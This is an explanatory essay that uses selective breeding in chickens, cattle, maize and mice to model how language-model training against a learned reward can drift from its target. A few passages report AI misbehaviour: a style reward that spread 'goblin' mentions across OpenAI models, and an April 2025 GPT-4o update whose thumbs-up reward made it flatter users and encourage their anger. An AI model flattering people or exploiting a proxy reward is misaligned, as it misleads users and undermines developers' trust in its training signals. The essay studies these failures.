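# Selective breeding as a model of optimization against a learned reward

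## What is being compared, and in what terms?

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which animals or plants become parents in each generation, usually by a quality that the breeder can measure. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something similar in the later stages of training. The model writes many outputs, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes outputs like the high-rated ones more common. In both cases, people spend a long time trying to raise a number that only approximates what they want. Breeders have done this for far longer and have recorded what else happened to their animals.

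Poultry researchers have kept one population of meat chickens unselected since 1957, while a second population from the same stock went through more than 40 years of selection for fast growth. Rosa (2022), in *Quantitative Methods Applied to Animal Breeding*, reports that at 56 days of age the selected birds weighed about 4 kg and the unselected ones about 800 g, with genes accounting for 85 to 90% of the difference and better feed for the rest. This growth harms the parent flocks, which carry much the same genes but have to live long enough to breed. During rearing, farmers limit them to 33 to 40% of what they would eat freely. *Food restriction reduces neurogenesis in the avian hippocampal formation*, a study of these hens, lists lower fertility, lameness, heart failure and more deaths among the problems that come with free feeding.

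The training case comes from OpenAI, whose models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, which the company had trained with a reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI staff checked, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". As creature words grew more common in answers written under the Nerdy instructions, they also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions.

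Breeders who selected chickens for growth got birds that cannot safely eat their fill, and OpenAI, after rewarding a style, got a model that kept mentioning goblins. Darwin knew this pattern from the breeders of his day, and wrote that anyone who keeps selecting one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) opens with that sentence and defines trait hitchhiking as the rise or fall during training of a behaviour that the reward does not target. The chicken case is more serious. The evidence for its cause is also stronger, because the birds were compared with an unselected population, whereas OpenAI worked out the cause of the goblins from an audit after the fact.

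### Genes, variation and inbreeding

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops, and an allele is one version of a gene. A chicken carries two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and passes one of the two at random to each chick. Most traits that interest breeders depend on a great many genes with small effects. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* (Hill, 2012) gives the example of human height. Pooled data on more than 180,000 people had revealed 180 places in the genome that affect height, which together explained only just over 10% of the variation.

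Variation here has an exact meaning. The variance of a trait is the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To see which part of the variance a breeder can use, Rosa splits an animal's measured performance y into four pieces:

y = μ + a + c + e

The population average is μ. The animal's breeding value, a, is the sum of the average effects its genes have on the trait when passed to offspring. The term c covers the effects of its particular combinations of alleles, and e covers everything other than genes, such as feed and infection. A parent passes on only one allele of each pair, which breaks up the combinations, so offspring do not inherit c predictably. A chick's expected breeding value is the average of its parents' breeding values, and its actual value varies around that average because each chick receives a different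 random half of each parent's alleles. If the additive variance stays constant across generations, this random sampling produces half of it in each generation.

The variance of a is the additive genetic variance. Dividing it by the total variance of the trait gives the heritability, h². If h² is 0.4, 40% of the trait's variance in the flock comes from genetic effects that parents pass on predictably.

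The genetic correlation between two traits measures how closely their inherited parts vary together. It arises when the same genes affect both traits, or when alleles for one tend to be inherited together with alleles for the other. A breeder who selects on one trait therefore also changes the other, which geneticists call the correlated response. Its expected size is the gain in the selected trait, multiplied by the genetic covariance of the two traits and divided by the additive genetic variance of the selected one. If the covariance is negative, the unselected trait falls as the selected one rises.

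Inbreeding is the mating of relatives. Relatives share alleles from common ancestors, so their offspring more often receive two copies of the same allele, and some alleles are harmful only when an animal has two copies. A Holstein bull named Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, carried one such allele. Through artificial insemination he had over 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters, according to *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health*. The same paper estimates that his faulty allele caused nearly 500,000 lost pregnancies worldwide. Breeders still had good reason to use him. UC Davis' *How a ‘Nonsense’ Genetic Mutation from a Bull Born in 1962* values the extra milk from his genes at about $30 billion and the losses from the mutation at about $420 million.

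Most of the harm from inbreeding is less dramatic than the loss of a calf. Geneticists call the general loss of health, fertility or vigour when parents are related inbreeding depression. The risk depends more on how few ancestors the animals share than on how many animals are alive. Geneticists measure this with the effective population size, which is the size of an ideal population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate. A breed of millions can have a small effective population size if most of its calves descend from a handful of bulls.

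### The breeder's equation

One short formula, which Walsh (2020), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, credits to the geneticist Jay Lush, predicts how far a single round of selection moves a population:

R = i × h² × σ_P

The response, R, is the offspring's average minus the average of the whole parental generation. The selection intensity, i, is how far the selected parents' average lies above the population's, in standard deviations. The heritability is h², and the standard deviation of the trait as measured is σ_P.

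Suppose a trait averages 100 in a flock, with a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.4, and the breeder keeps the best fifth. If the trait is normally distributed, i = 1.40, so the chosen parents average 114. The response is 1.40 × 0.4 × 10 = 5.6, so the next generation averages 105.6. The parents' other 8.4 points came from good conditions and lucky combinations of alleles, which their young do not inherit.

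Stricter selection increases the gain, but with diminishing returns. In Walsh's table, the selection intensity is 0.80 when a breeder keeps the best half and 2.67 when a breeder keeps the best hundredth. Going from keeping one candidate in five as a parent to keeping one in a hundred is twenty times as strict, but does not quite double the gain.

The same equation can also be written as R = i × r × σ_A, which separates the quality of the measurement from the amount of variation. Here σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values, and r, the accuracy, is the correlation between the measure used for selection and the true breeding value. When breeders select on an animal's own performance, r is the square root of heritability, about 0.63 in the example. Records on relatives can raise r, as can genomic selection, in which breeders choose parents by a statistical prediction from their DNA.

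### Policies, rewards and best-of-n

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt, which is the text a user types in. Researchers call the full set of these probabilities the model's policy. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads probability across outputs, and a policy with zero entropy always gives the same output to the same prompt.

In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company gives the model, or policy, a prompt, rates its responses with one or more reward signals, and adjusts it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. For arithmetic, the rating can be a simple check of the answer, but there is no such check for helpfulness, and asking a person to judge every response would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second model, the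 reward model, on a limited set of human judgements and use it to score the rest. Its score is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what people would have said.

A simpler method is best-of-n, in which the developer draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This is very similar to a breeder keeping the top fraction of a flock, except that the chosen output has no offspring, because the method does not change the model.

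A common measure of how hard a developer has optimized is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the one it started from. For best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI estimated that reinforcement learning could usefully take its policy to a KL divergence of around 10 nats, and calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer to get as far. Overoptimization begins beyond some distance, where a higher proxy score goes with a worse result on what people wanted.

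### How the terms line up

The main correspondences in this comparison come from Soubki and colleagues, who treat a prompt together with its output as one member of a population. In their scheme, the policy determines how common each member is, and a training step changes those frequencies.

| Breeding | Training on a reward |
|---|---|
| Individual animal | Output, together with its prompt |
| Population | Policy |
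| Measured trait, such as body weight | Proxy score, such as a reward model's rating |
| Choice of parents | Change in the probabilities of outputs |
| One generation | One training step |

If a policy mentions goblins in 10% of its outputs and a training step makes each of those outputs 1.2 times as likely, their share rises to 12% and the share of other outputs falls slightly. A flock changes in the same way when birds of one kind leave more chicks than the rest. The population of outputs is more notional than a flock, though, because nobody can list everything a policy might produce. Each training step works from a small sample. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 16 questions. Outputs also have no parents or genes, and writers have disputed whether the comparison still holds given that difference.

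The target is what the breeder or developer wants and the proxy only approximates. In breeding, the word has two meanings. One is the breeder's full objective, a profitable and healthy animal. Rosa writes this as a sum T, in which the breeding value for each trait that matters is weighted by its economic worth. No one can observe T directly, so breeders rank their animals on a selection index I, a weighted sum of whatever they have measured, with the weights set so that I predicts T as closely as possible. T may include traits that are never measured. *Selection index theory for populations under directional and stabilizing selection* calls the objective total merit and does not require it to be a simple sum, so it can include traits where more is better only up to a point.

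The other reading is fitness, an organism's ability to survive and reproduce. Breeders don't set out to maximize it, but every population needs enough of it to continue. The fast-growing chicken is a success by the breeder's objective, since the meat is worth the trouble of rationing its parents, but its fitness has fallen, because its parents breed well only while a farmer restricts their food. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes growth and reproduction as negatively correlated in these birds, and breeding companies select their female lines on both. Breeders also can't ignore fitness entirely because, as Hill points out, natural selection continues within breeding programmes, for instance when animals die before anyone has recorded them.

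In training, the obvious counterpart of the breeder's objective is what the developer wants from the model, but it isn't clear what corresponds to fitness, since a model's outputs don't survive or reproduce. Later sections specify which sense of "target" applies.

### The claims under test

Breeders' experience suggests three claims about heavy optimization against a proxy, and each needs testing twice, on animals and on AI systems.

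Selection uses up the variation it depends on. The breeder's equation multiplies intensity by heritability, so once every animal carries the same alleles for a trait, the response to selection is zero however strict the breeder is. Walsh sets students a problem in which the best 5% breed and heritability is 0.25; the population then gains half a standard deviation per generation, or five in ten generations. That answer holds only if selection leaves heritability unchanged. The corresponding worry in training is that the policy's entropy falls until its outputs are so alike that there is nothing left to select between.

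For animals, the claim is that inbreeding does damage because strict selection leaves few parents, their descendants end up mating with relatives, and health and fertility suffer. The claim is harder even to state for AI because outputs do not mate, but developers do train models on text that models wrote. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the model-written data it had used to train GPT-5.5, a model that never had the Nerdy personality.

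The proxy can improve while the target does not. In breeding, the measured trait can keep rising while the breeder's full objective stalls or fitness declines. In training, scores improve while the model gets worse at what its developers wanted. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the updated model also flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

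## How does selection use up the variation it works on?

Walsh's ten-generation forecast assumes constant heritability, but selection reduces the genetic variation that heritability depends on. Favourable alleles replace their alternatives. When only a few parents breed, some of the flock's alleles are also lost by chance. Parents selected by the same test resemble one another, so their offspring vary less. This last reduction appears within a generation or two and mostly reverses when selection stops, but alleles lost from a closed flock do not come back.

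### Fixation

Suppose the flock carries two alleles at one locus, or place in the genome. If p is the frequency of the allele that raises the trait, a is the amount each copy adds, and the animals mate at random, the locus contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the additive genetic variance. As selection raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, the contribution falls from 0.5a² to 0.18a² and then 0.02a². It reaches zero at p = 1, when every animal has two copies of the favourable allele, which geneticists call fixation. Selection can then do nothing more at that locus unless a mutation or an outside animal brings in a new allele.

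Selection can temporarily increase the variance in a flock whose best alleles are mostly rare, before those alleles approach fixation, because an allele's contribution to the variance nearly triples as its frequency rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

Selection uses up variation faster when fewer genes affect the trait. One round of selection changes p by roughly i × a × p(1 − p) / σ_P. Suppose the flock in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 10 and an additive variance of 40, and that this variance comes from 1,000 loci of equal effect, all with p = 0.5. Each favourable copy then adds 0.28 points. When the breeder keeps the best fifth, p rises from 0.50 to 0.51 at each locus. Together these shifts produce the whole response of 5.6 points, but they lower the variance by only 0.04%. With ten loci instead of 1,000, each copy would add 2.8 points, p would rise to 0.60, and the variance would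 fall by about 4% in one generation. The most that selection could raise the average, by fixing every favourable allele, is 28 points with ten loci and 283 with 1,000.

### Chance loss

Allele frequencies also change without selection, because each parent passes on one of its two copies of each locus at random. Geneticists call this drift. N_e parents carry 2N_e copies of a locus, so two copies drawn at random from the next generation have a 1/(2N_e) chance of descending from the same parental copy. Heterozygosity, the expected share of animals with two different alleles at a locus, is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/(2N_e) each generation. Additive variance is proportional to heterozygosity, 2p(1 − p), so it shrinks by the same factor on average. At an effective population size (N_e) of 50, a flock loses 1% of its variance per generation and half of it in about 69 generations. At an effective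 size of 10, it loses 5% per generation and half within 14 generations.

Drift removes good alleles along with bad ones. In *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, Pook, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) simulated a breeding programme for a trait affected by 1,000 loci. Each generation had 1,000 candidates, and the best 40 males and 100 females became parents. After 50 generations, 74.5% of the loci were fixed, meaning only one allele remained, and at nearly a quarter of those it was the worse allele.

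Strict selection speeds up drift, and the small number of parents is only part of the reason. The geneticist Alan Robertson pointed out in 1961 that relatives resemble each other, so a breeder who picks one outstanding animal tends to pick its siblings as well, and later their young. A few families then supply much of the next generation. Hill, in *Impact of selection on effective population size*, gives Robertson's estimate for N parents chosen on their own performance:

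N_e = N / (1 + 4i²t)

Here t is the correlation between siblings in the selected trait. For full siblings in the example flock, t would be about 0.2, which makes the effective size N/2.6. This estimate is too low. Hill's own simulations showed a smaller effect than the formula predicted, and he admits he did not see why. Wray and Thompson showed in 1990 that the formula overstates the effect because the offspring of good parents compete against a flock that has also improved, so they keep less of their advantage than Robertson had assumed. Wray and Thompson calculated that selection can make inbreeding accumulate about 75% faster than it would without selection, which corresponds to an effective size of N/1.75.

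The effect can be larger when breeders use information from relatives or DNA, because family members then get similar predictions and rank close together. If chance alone decided which families supplied the parents, 40 fathers and 100 mothers would give an effective population size of 114, and inbreeding would rise by 0.44% per generation. In the simulation by Pook and colleagues, where breeders selected on predictions from DNA, it rose by about 1.5%.

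### The Bulmer effect

Selection also reduces variance before any allele has disappeared. This is the Bulmer effect, after Michael Bulmer, who worked it out in 1971. The chosen parents all lie above the same cut-off, so they differ from each other less than the flock does. If x is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average, selection removes a share k of the variance in measured performance among the parents:

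k = i(i − x)

For the best fifth, i is 1.40 and x is 0.84, so k is 0.78. The parents' breeding values keep more of their variance than their measured performance does, because performance reflects breeding value only in part. Their variance falls by the share k × h². Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, combines this with the variance that arises afresh within families to predict each generation from the one before:

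V_next = ½(1 − k × h²)V_now + ½V_0

V_0 is the additive variance before selection began. In the example flock, the parents' breeding values have a variance of (1 − 0.78 × 0.4) × 40, or 27.5. Half of that, plus half of the original 40, gives the offspring an additive variance of about 33.8. The remaining variance stays at 60, so heritability drops to 0.36 and the next response is 4.9 points instead of 5.6. If the breeder goes on keeping the best fifth, the recursion gives these values:

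| Round of selection | Additive variance | Heritability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.40 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 31.7 | 0.35 | 4.6 |
| Eventual level | 31.5 | 0.34 | 4.6 |

The loss levels off because of the term ½V_0, the half of the variance that Mendelian sampling, the random draw of parental alleles, renews in each generation. Choosing a hen does not make her own pairs of alleles match, so selection among parents reduces the variance between families but not the variance within them. Each generation, half of the existing shortfall disappears and selection adds to what remains. After the first round, the flock's variance is 6.2 below its original 40. In the next generation, 3.1 of that shortfall remains and selection adds about 4.8, bringing it to 7.9. The shortfall stops growing when the amount selection adds equals the amount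 recovered.

The variance is missing because selection creates associations between loci. An animal with a poor allele at one locus can only pass the cut-off if it has good alleles elsewhere, so good alleles occur together in the parents slightly less often than chance would predict. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* (Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two loci and four equally common types: one with both good alleles, one with neither, and two with one each. Suppose selection raises the first type from 25% to 30% and lowers the second from 25% to 20%. Each good allele now has a frequency of 55%. If the two were independent, 30.25% of the population would have both, but only 30% do. Such small deficits matter across many loci because good and poor alleles partly cancel within each animal, which brings the animals' totals closer together.

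Parents reshuffle their alleles when they form eggs and sperm, which halves the association between genes on different chromosomes. The hidden variance therefore returns once selection stops. Dekkers works through an example with stronger selection, in which breeders keep the best 5% for a trait with a heritability of 0.5. The additive variance falls from 100 to 78 after one round and to 73 after five. When the breeders then choose parents at random, the variance rises to 87 in one generation and to 99 in five, while the flock's average stays at its new level.

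Genes on the same chromosome separate less often, so their associations last longer. Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, calculated the eventual loss of additive variance for a trait with an additive variance of 50 and a total variance of 100. With k at 0.75, close to the value for keeping the best fifth, the loss is about 12 if all the genes reshuffle freely. It is about 27 with the amount of linkage he thought plausible for the fruit fly, which has few chromosomes. The variance does not quite recover fully when selection stops, because with a finite number of genes selection will also have changed some allele frequencies permanently. Still, the temporary loss can be larger than the permanent one for decades. Misztal and colleagues report that Manech Tête Rousse dairy sheep lost about 13% of their genetic variance for milk yield in 30 years, 10% from the Bulmer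 effect and 3% from rising relatedness.

### Robertson's theory of limits

In 1960 Robertson worked out how far selection could move a closed population in total. The simplest version of his argument needs only the breeder's equation and drift. If the breeder selects equally hard every time, the response in each generation is proportional to the additive variance. Drift multiplies that variance by 1 − 1/(2N_e) each generation, so the responses form a geometric series:

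total response = R × [1 + (1 − 1/(2N_e)) + (1 − 1/(2N_e))² + …] = 2N_e × R

The total gain can reach about 2N_e × R, where N_e is the effective population size and R is the response in the first generation. A flock with an effective size of 10 that gains 5.6 points in the first generation can gain about 112 points in all. Half of the total gain has come when half of the variance is gone, which takes 2N_e × ln 2, or about 1.4N_e, generations.

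This calculation leaves out the Bulmer effect and treats selection on each gene as too weak to speed up the loss of variance noticeably. To see what happens when that fails, Robertson followed single alleles. The chance that a favourable allele at frequency p eventually reaches fixation is

u = (1 − e^(−4N_e × s × p)) / (1 − e^(−4N_e × s)), where s = i × a / σ_P

With no selection, an allele's chance of fixation, u, equals its starting frequency, p, because only drift changes its frequency. In the 1,000-locus flock, the selection coefficient, s, is about 0.04. At an effective size of 10, each favourable allele has a 69% chance of fixation, and the flock ends up about 106 points above its starting average, close to the 112 given by the simple formula, 2N_e times the first response. At an effective size of 50, the formula gives 560 points, which is impossible because fixing every favourable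 allele would add only 283. The chance of fixation at that size is 98%, and the gain is about 272. For additive genes, the formula therefore gives an upper bound, which a population approaches only where drift affects each allele more than selection does.

In the same formula, an allele's chance of fixation depends on effective population size and selection intensity only through their product, N_e × i. The limit therefore depends on that product too, so a breeder who doubles one and halves the other has the same expected limit.

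According to *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse*, the total response can go well beyond 2N_e times the first response when there is dominance. Rare recessive alleles, which affect the trait only in animals with two copies, can also lengthen the half-life from 1.4N_e generations to 2N_e. Selection can hardly act on such an allele until it is common enough for some animals to inherit it from both parents.

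### Early gain and final gain

A breeder who can measure only a fixed number of animals has to trade effective population size (N_e) against selection intensity (i), because stricter selection leaves fewer parents. King reports in *Genetic exhaustion in single-purpose breeds* that, under Robertson's theory, the greatest long-term response comes from keeping half of the population as parents in each generation.

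The reason is a property of the normal curve. If the breeder measures T animals and keeps a share α, there are T × α parents. The selection intensity is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by α. When the two are multiplied, α cancels:

N × i = T × (height of the normal curve at the cut-off)

The curve is highest in the middle, where a cut-off keeps exactly half. Keeping the best fifth gives 70% of the maximum, and keeping the best twentieth gives 26%.

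The table below applies the simple version of the theory to the example flock. It assumes that 100 animals are measured per generation and that the effective size equals the number of parents.

| Share kept | Gain in first generation | Gain after 10 | Gain after 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 3.2 | 31 | 126 | 319 |
| Best fifth | 5.6 | 50 | 161 | 224 |
| Best twentieth | 8.3 | 54 | 82 | 83 |

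Keeping the best twentieth is ahead for 12 generations but gains little after that. Keeping the best half takes more than 100 generations to overtake keeping the best fifth. In large populations, strict selection loses less of the final gain than it does in these figures. King notes that the limit there changes little over a wide range of selected shares, so breeders can select harder without losing much of the final gain. This follows from the fixation formula, because a larger N_e × i adds little once almost every favourable allele is going to reach fixation anyway.

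Simulations with realistic details show the same conflict. When Pook and colleagues cut the number of parents by 30%, the gain after 15 generations was 10% higher and inbreeding was 42% higher. The stricter programmes lost their lead between generations 35 and 50, which is roughly 90 to 125 years if a dairy cattle generation takes 2.5 years, as they assume. They acknowledge that a company that selected more gently for the sake of the distant future might not survive to benefit.

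Robertson's theory predicts that larger populations gain more in the long run, but much of what breeders call long-term planning is short by the theory's standards. *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs* compared simulated programmes over 20 years and found the highest gain at an effective population size of only about 10. The study concludes that 20 years was too short to show the advantage of larger populations.

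### Many genes, recombination and new mutations

Breeders usually use an even simpler model of heredity than Robertson's single alleles. The infinitesimal model assumes infinitely many unlinked genes, each with an infinitely small effect. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls it "practical but biologically unrealistic", but the 1,000-locus flock is already close to it. Under this model, selection can move the average a long way while barely changing any allele's frequency, so the variance lost to fixation of selected alleles is negligible. The Bulmer effect and drift still reduce the variance, but drift is slow in a very large population, so the response can continue almost indefinitely at a rate slightly reduced by the Bulmer effect.

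The infinitesimal model assumes infinitely many genes, which no real trait has, so it must fail eventually. Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, explains that the model works only if the variation present in the population is small compared with the extremes that selection could build from it. Human height plausibly meets that condition because it has many known loci of small effect, but a trait that depends on a few major genes does not.

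Selection can reach those extremes only because recombination puts parental alleles into new combinations. Without recombination or mutation, a population can do no better than its best existing member. Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, modelled strong selection on such a population. Over a wide range of population sizes and selection strengths, the type that took over was only two to three standard deviations above the starting average, and the best type often died out by chance while it was still rare. In the simulation by Pook and colleagues, which included recombination, the average rose by 26 genetic standard deviations in 50 generations. The best of 1,000 founders would have been little more than three standard deviations above the starting average, so the later animals carried combinations of alleles that no founder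 had.

Recombination can only rearrange the alleles still present, so once these are fixed, further progress depends on mutation. In many traits and species, mutation adds about a thousandth of the non-genetic variance to the additive variance each generation. In the example flock, that would be 0.06, against an initial additive variance of 40. Drift removes a fraction 1/(2N_e) of the additive variance each generation, so gains and losses balance when that variance is 2N_e × 0.06. With an effective size of 50, the flock would settle at an additive variance of 6 and keep gaining about one point per generation. With an effective size of 333, mutation alone could maintain the original 40. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* cites direct evidence of this supply from completely uniform populations, which respond to selection after an initial delay. However, breeders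 may not be able to use all the new variation, since many mutations that improve the selected trait also harm the animal in other ways.

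## Do populations under long selection run out of variation?

The longest test of these predictions is a maize experiment that C. G. Hopkins began at the University of Illinois in 1896. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews its first 106 generations. Hopkins started four lines from one variety, Burr's White, and he and his successors selected one line each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernels. In each generation they analysed individual ears and bred from roughly the best fifth, most recently 12 ears out of 60.

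### Lines that kept responding

Burr's White contained about 47 g of oil per kilogram of kernel. After 100 generations the high-oil line contained 224 g and was still gaining about 1.6 g per generation, compared with 2.2 g at the start. Protein in the high-protein line had risen from about 109 g to 269 g per kilogram and was also still increasing.

The simple version of Robertson's theory predicts a much lower limit. Dudley reports that the inbreeding coefficient, here the expected share of heterozygosity lost, was above 0.8 in every line by generation 70. Losing that much in 70 generations implies an effective population size (N_e) of about 22 at most. With an initial response (R) of 2.2 g, the predicted limit of 2N_e × R is at most about 97 g, but the high-oil line gained 177 g.

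One explanation is that most alleles for high oil were rare in Burr's White. Selection on rare alleles increases the variance at first, which the formula ignores. Dudley estimated from the response that the high-oil and low-oil lines differed at at least 54 loci, and that the high-oil alleles started at a frequency of 0.20 to 0.25. The estimated number of loci depends on how far apart the lines are, so it rose to 69 when the high-oil line improved further. But DNA markers in crosses between the two lines gave a similar figure, identifying 51 to 54 regions of the genome that affect oil.

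Mutation probably helped too. At an effective size of 22, mutation at the usual rate would by itself keep heritability at about 0.04, about half the 0.08 that Dudley calculates from the response in generations 59 to 88. Interactions between genes may also have released variation, because an allele that has no effect alongside some genes can have one alongside others. The gain in protein also rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g per generation after the breeders began adding nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, presumably because plants with alleles for more protein now had enough nitrogen to make it.

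Heritability fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08, but the yearly gain in oil fell by only about a quarter. As the average oil content rose, ears within the high lines differed more from each other, so the best fifth stood further above the rest. The genetic variance of the high lines did not change significantly between generations 69 and 98.

The low lines stopped responding by generation 76. They had less room to change, since a line that starts at 47 g of oil can lose at most 47 g. If the alleles for high oil started at a frequency of 0.25, those for low oil were already at 0.75, and fixing all the low-oil alleles would move the average only a third as far as fixing all the high-oil ones. The low line would therefore run out of variation sooner. But both low lines still had significant genetic variance in generation 65, so running out of variation may not be the whole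 explanation.

Chickens selected in Virginia show the same asymmetry. Researchers crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rocks in 1957 and have since bred every year from the heaviest eight-week-old birds in one line and the lightest in another. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* (Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues, 2015) reports average weights of 1,412 g in the heavy line and 170 g in the light line after 40 generations. By generation 57, the heavy birds weighed 16 times as much as the light ones.

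To find out how much variation this had removed, Sheng and colleagues crossed the two lines at generation 40 and interbred the descendants until the fifteenth generation, which shuffled the two sets of alleles. They then tested 99 regions of the genome where the lines had fixed different alleles. Sixteen affected weight, under a lenient threshold at which about a fifth of such findings would be false. No single allele added more than 29 g, but together the sixteen regions explained at least 40% of the difference in weight between the lines. Sheng and colleagues conclude that fixation in these regions had used up about half of the additive variance in 40 generations. They had no DNA from the founders, so they inferred this from the variance in the crossed birds.

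The heavy line kept growing despite that loss, and some of its later gain probably came from a new mutation. Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens*, found a stretch of chromosome 1 that still varied in the heavy line at generation 40 but was uniform by generation 50. They think a favourable mutation appeared there between generations 40 and 45. The light line stopped responding to selection after about 25 generations, which they attribute to reduced fitness.

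### How to tell why a line has stopped

A line may stop responding to selection because it has no additive variance left, because natural selection cancels the breeder's choices (for instance, when the most extreme animals have few offspring), or because the trait has reached a physical limit, whatever alleles the animals carry. The line's average looks the same in all three cases, so geneticists have to intervene to tell them apart.

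The most direct test is to reverse the selection. Groen Kennisnet's *13.4 Selection limits*, a page on a Dutch agricultural education site, explains that if a line at its limit responds to selection in the opposite direction, it still has genetic variation. Researchers can also choose parents at random for some generations, or cross the line with another that has reached its own limit. In the simplest cases, they should see the following:

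| Cause of the plateau | Parents chosen at random | Selection reversed | Cross between lines at their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation left | Average stays the same | No response | New progress, if the lines had fixed different alleles |
| Natural selection opposes the breeder | Average slips back | Quick response | Little lasting progress |
| A physical ceiling | Average changes little | Response | Little lasting progress |

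### Large mice that ran out of variation

*The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse I* (Roberts, 1966) reviewed seven lines of mice from one Edinburgh laboratory, four selected for large size and three for small. All stopped responding to selection after 10 to 30 generations. At six weeks of age, the large mice levelled off at about 30 g and the small ones at about 12 g.

The populations were small, with effective sizes (N_e) of 15 to 20. If drift had been the main cause of the lost variance, half of the total gain should have taken about 1.4N_e generations, or 20 to 28, but it took between 4 and 10. Roberts inferred that selection had fixed the favourable alleles quickly, before chance could remove many of them, and that it had acted on no more than about 20 loci with large effects. He called the exhaustion of variation an adequate explanation of the limits but did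 not think his figures ruled out other explanations.

Roberts (1966) then tested the explanation directly in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse II*. A large line at its limit did not change when he chose parents at random or selected for small size, so its additive variance was effectively gone. A small line, by contrast, moved slightly back towards its original weight when he chose parents at random, and it responded readily to selection for large size. Roberts thought natural selection had kept alleles for larger size in the small line because the smallest mice more often died before he could weigh them.

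The two lines, bred in the same laboratory, had stopped responding to selection for different reasons. Even the exhausted line rose sharply in weight after 20 generations at its limit, probably because a rare recombination had brought useful alleles together.

In *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse III*, Roberts (1967) crossed the four large lines and selected for another 18 generations. The mice reached 40 g, 25% more than the heaviest of the original lines at its limit. Variation had therefore run out within each closed line but not across the four, because each line lacked favourable alleles that at least one of the others carried.

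The combined line then died out because the females became too fat to breed. Roberts avoided the problem in a line derived from it by mating the mice at five weeks, before they had grown so fat.

Crossing the three small lines achieved little. After 24 generations of further selection, the mice were still heavier than two of the original lines had been. Natural selection did not obviously cause this, since 95% of matings were fertile and 96% of the young survived to weaning. Roberts suspected that favourable and unfavourable alleles lay close together on the same chromosomes, but he did not think this was the full explanation. A poor response to a cross is therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests.

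The timing of selection after a cross can matter for the same reason. Roberts let some descendants of the large lines mate at random for seven generations, which gave recombination time to separate linked alleles. When he then selected them, they responded at once and, although they started lighter, caught up after eight generations with the line he had selected from the beginning.

### Plateaus with variation left

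Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015), in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, started with far less variation than Roberts. They took two almost completely inbred commercial maize lines, selected for early or late flowering, and fertilized each chosen plant with its own pollen. The families selected for early flowering kept flowering earlier for 16 generations, even though a population like this should run out of variation almost immediately.

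Most of the late families stopped responding to selection after seven generations, although their plants still differed genetically in flowering time. The latest-flowering plants, which the researchers most wanted to breed from, were less fertile and did not contribute to the next generation. One late family kept responding until generation 14, when the researchers had to abandon it because it flowered too late in the season to produce viable offspring.

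Mice bred for wheel running stopped improving without any clear loss of fertility. Researchers gave young mice access to running wheels for six days and bred from the male and female in each family that ran furthest on the last two days. They selected four lines of ten breeding pairs this way and kept four unselected lines for comparison. *Limits to Behavioral Evolution* (Careau, Wolak and colleagues, 2013) analysed 31 generations and nearly 18,000 mice. The selected lines reached a plateau between generations 17 and 25, when they ran about 2.5 to 3 times as far as the unselected mice.

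The selected lines had less additive variance than the unselected ones, but most still had some after they stopped improving. Careau and colleagues judged the reduction too small to explain why improvement stopped. They also did not find that natural selection was counteracting the breeders' selection. Litter size did not fall significantly in any selected line, and the parents still ran much further than average even when each parent's running was weighted by the number of pups it left.

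DNA from later generations gives some support for a physical ceiling. In *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues (2024) compared the selected and unselected lines at generations 22 and 61. They found 258 regions that differed at generation 22 but only 11 at generation 61, and the strongest regions hardly overlapped between the two generations. They suggest that once mice run as far as something such as joint pain allows, many combinations of alleles are equally good. Alleles that were useful before the limit can then become rarer without reducing how far the mice run.

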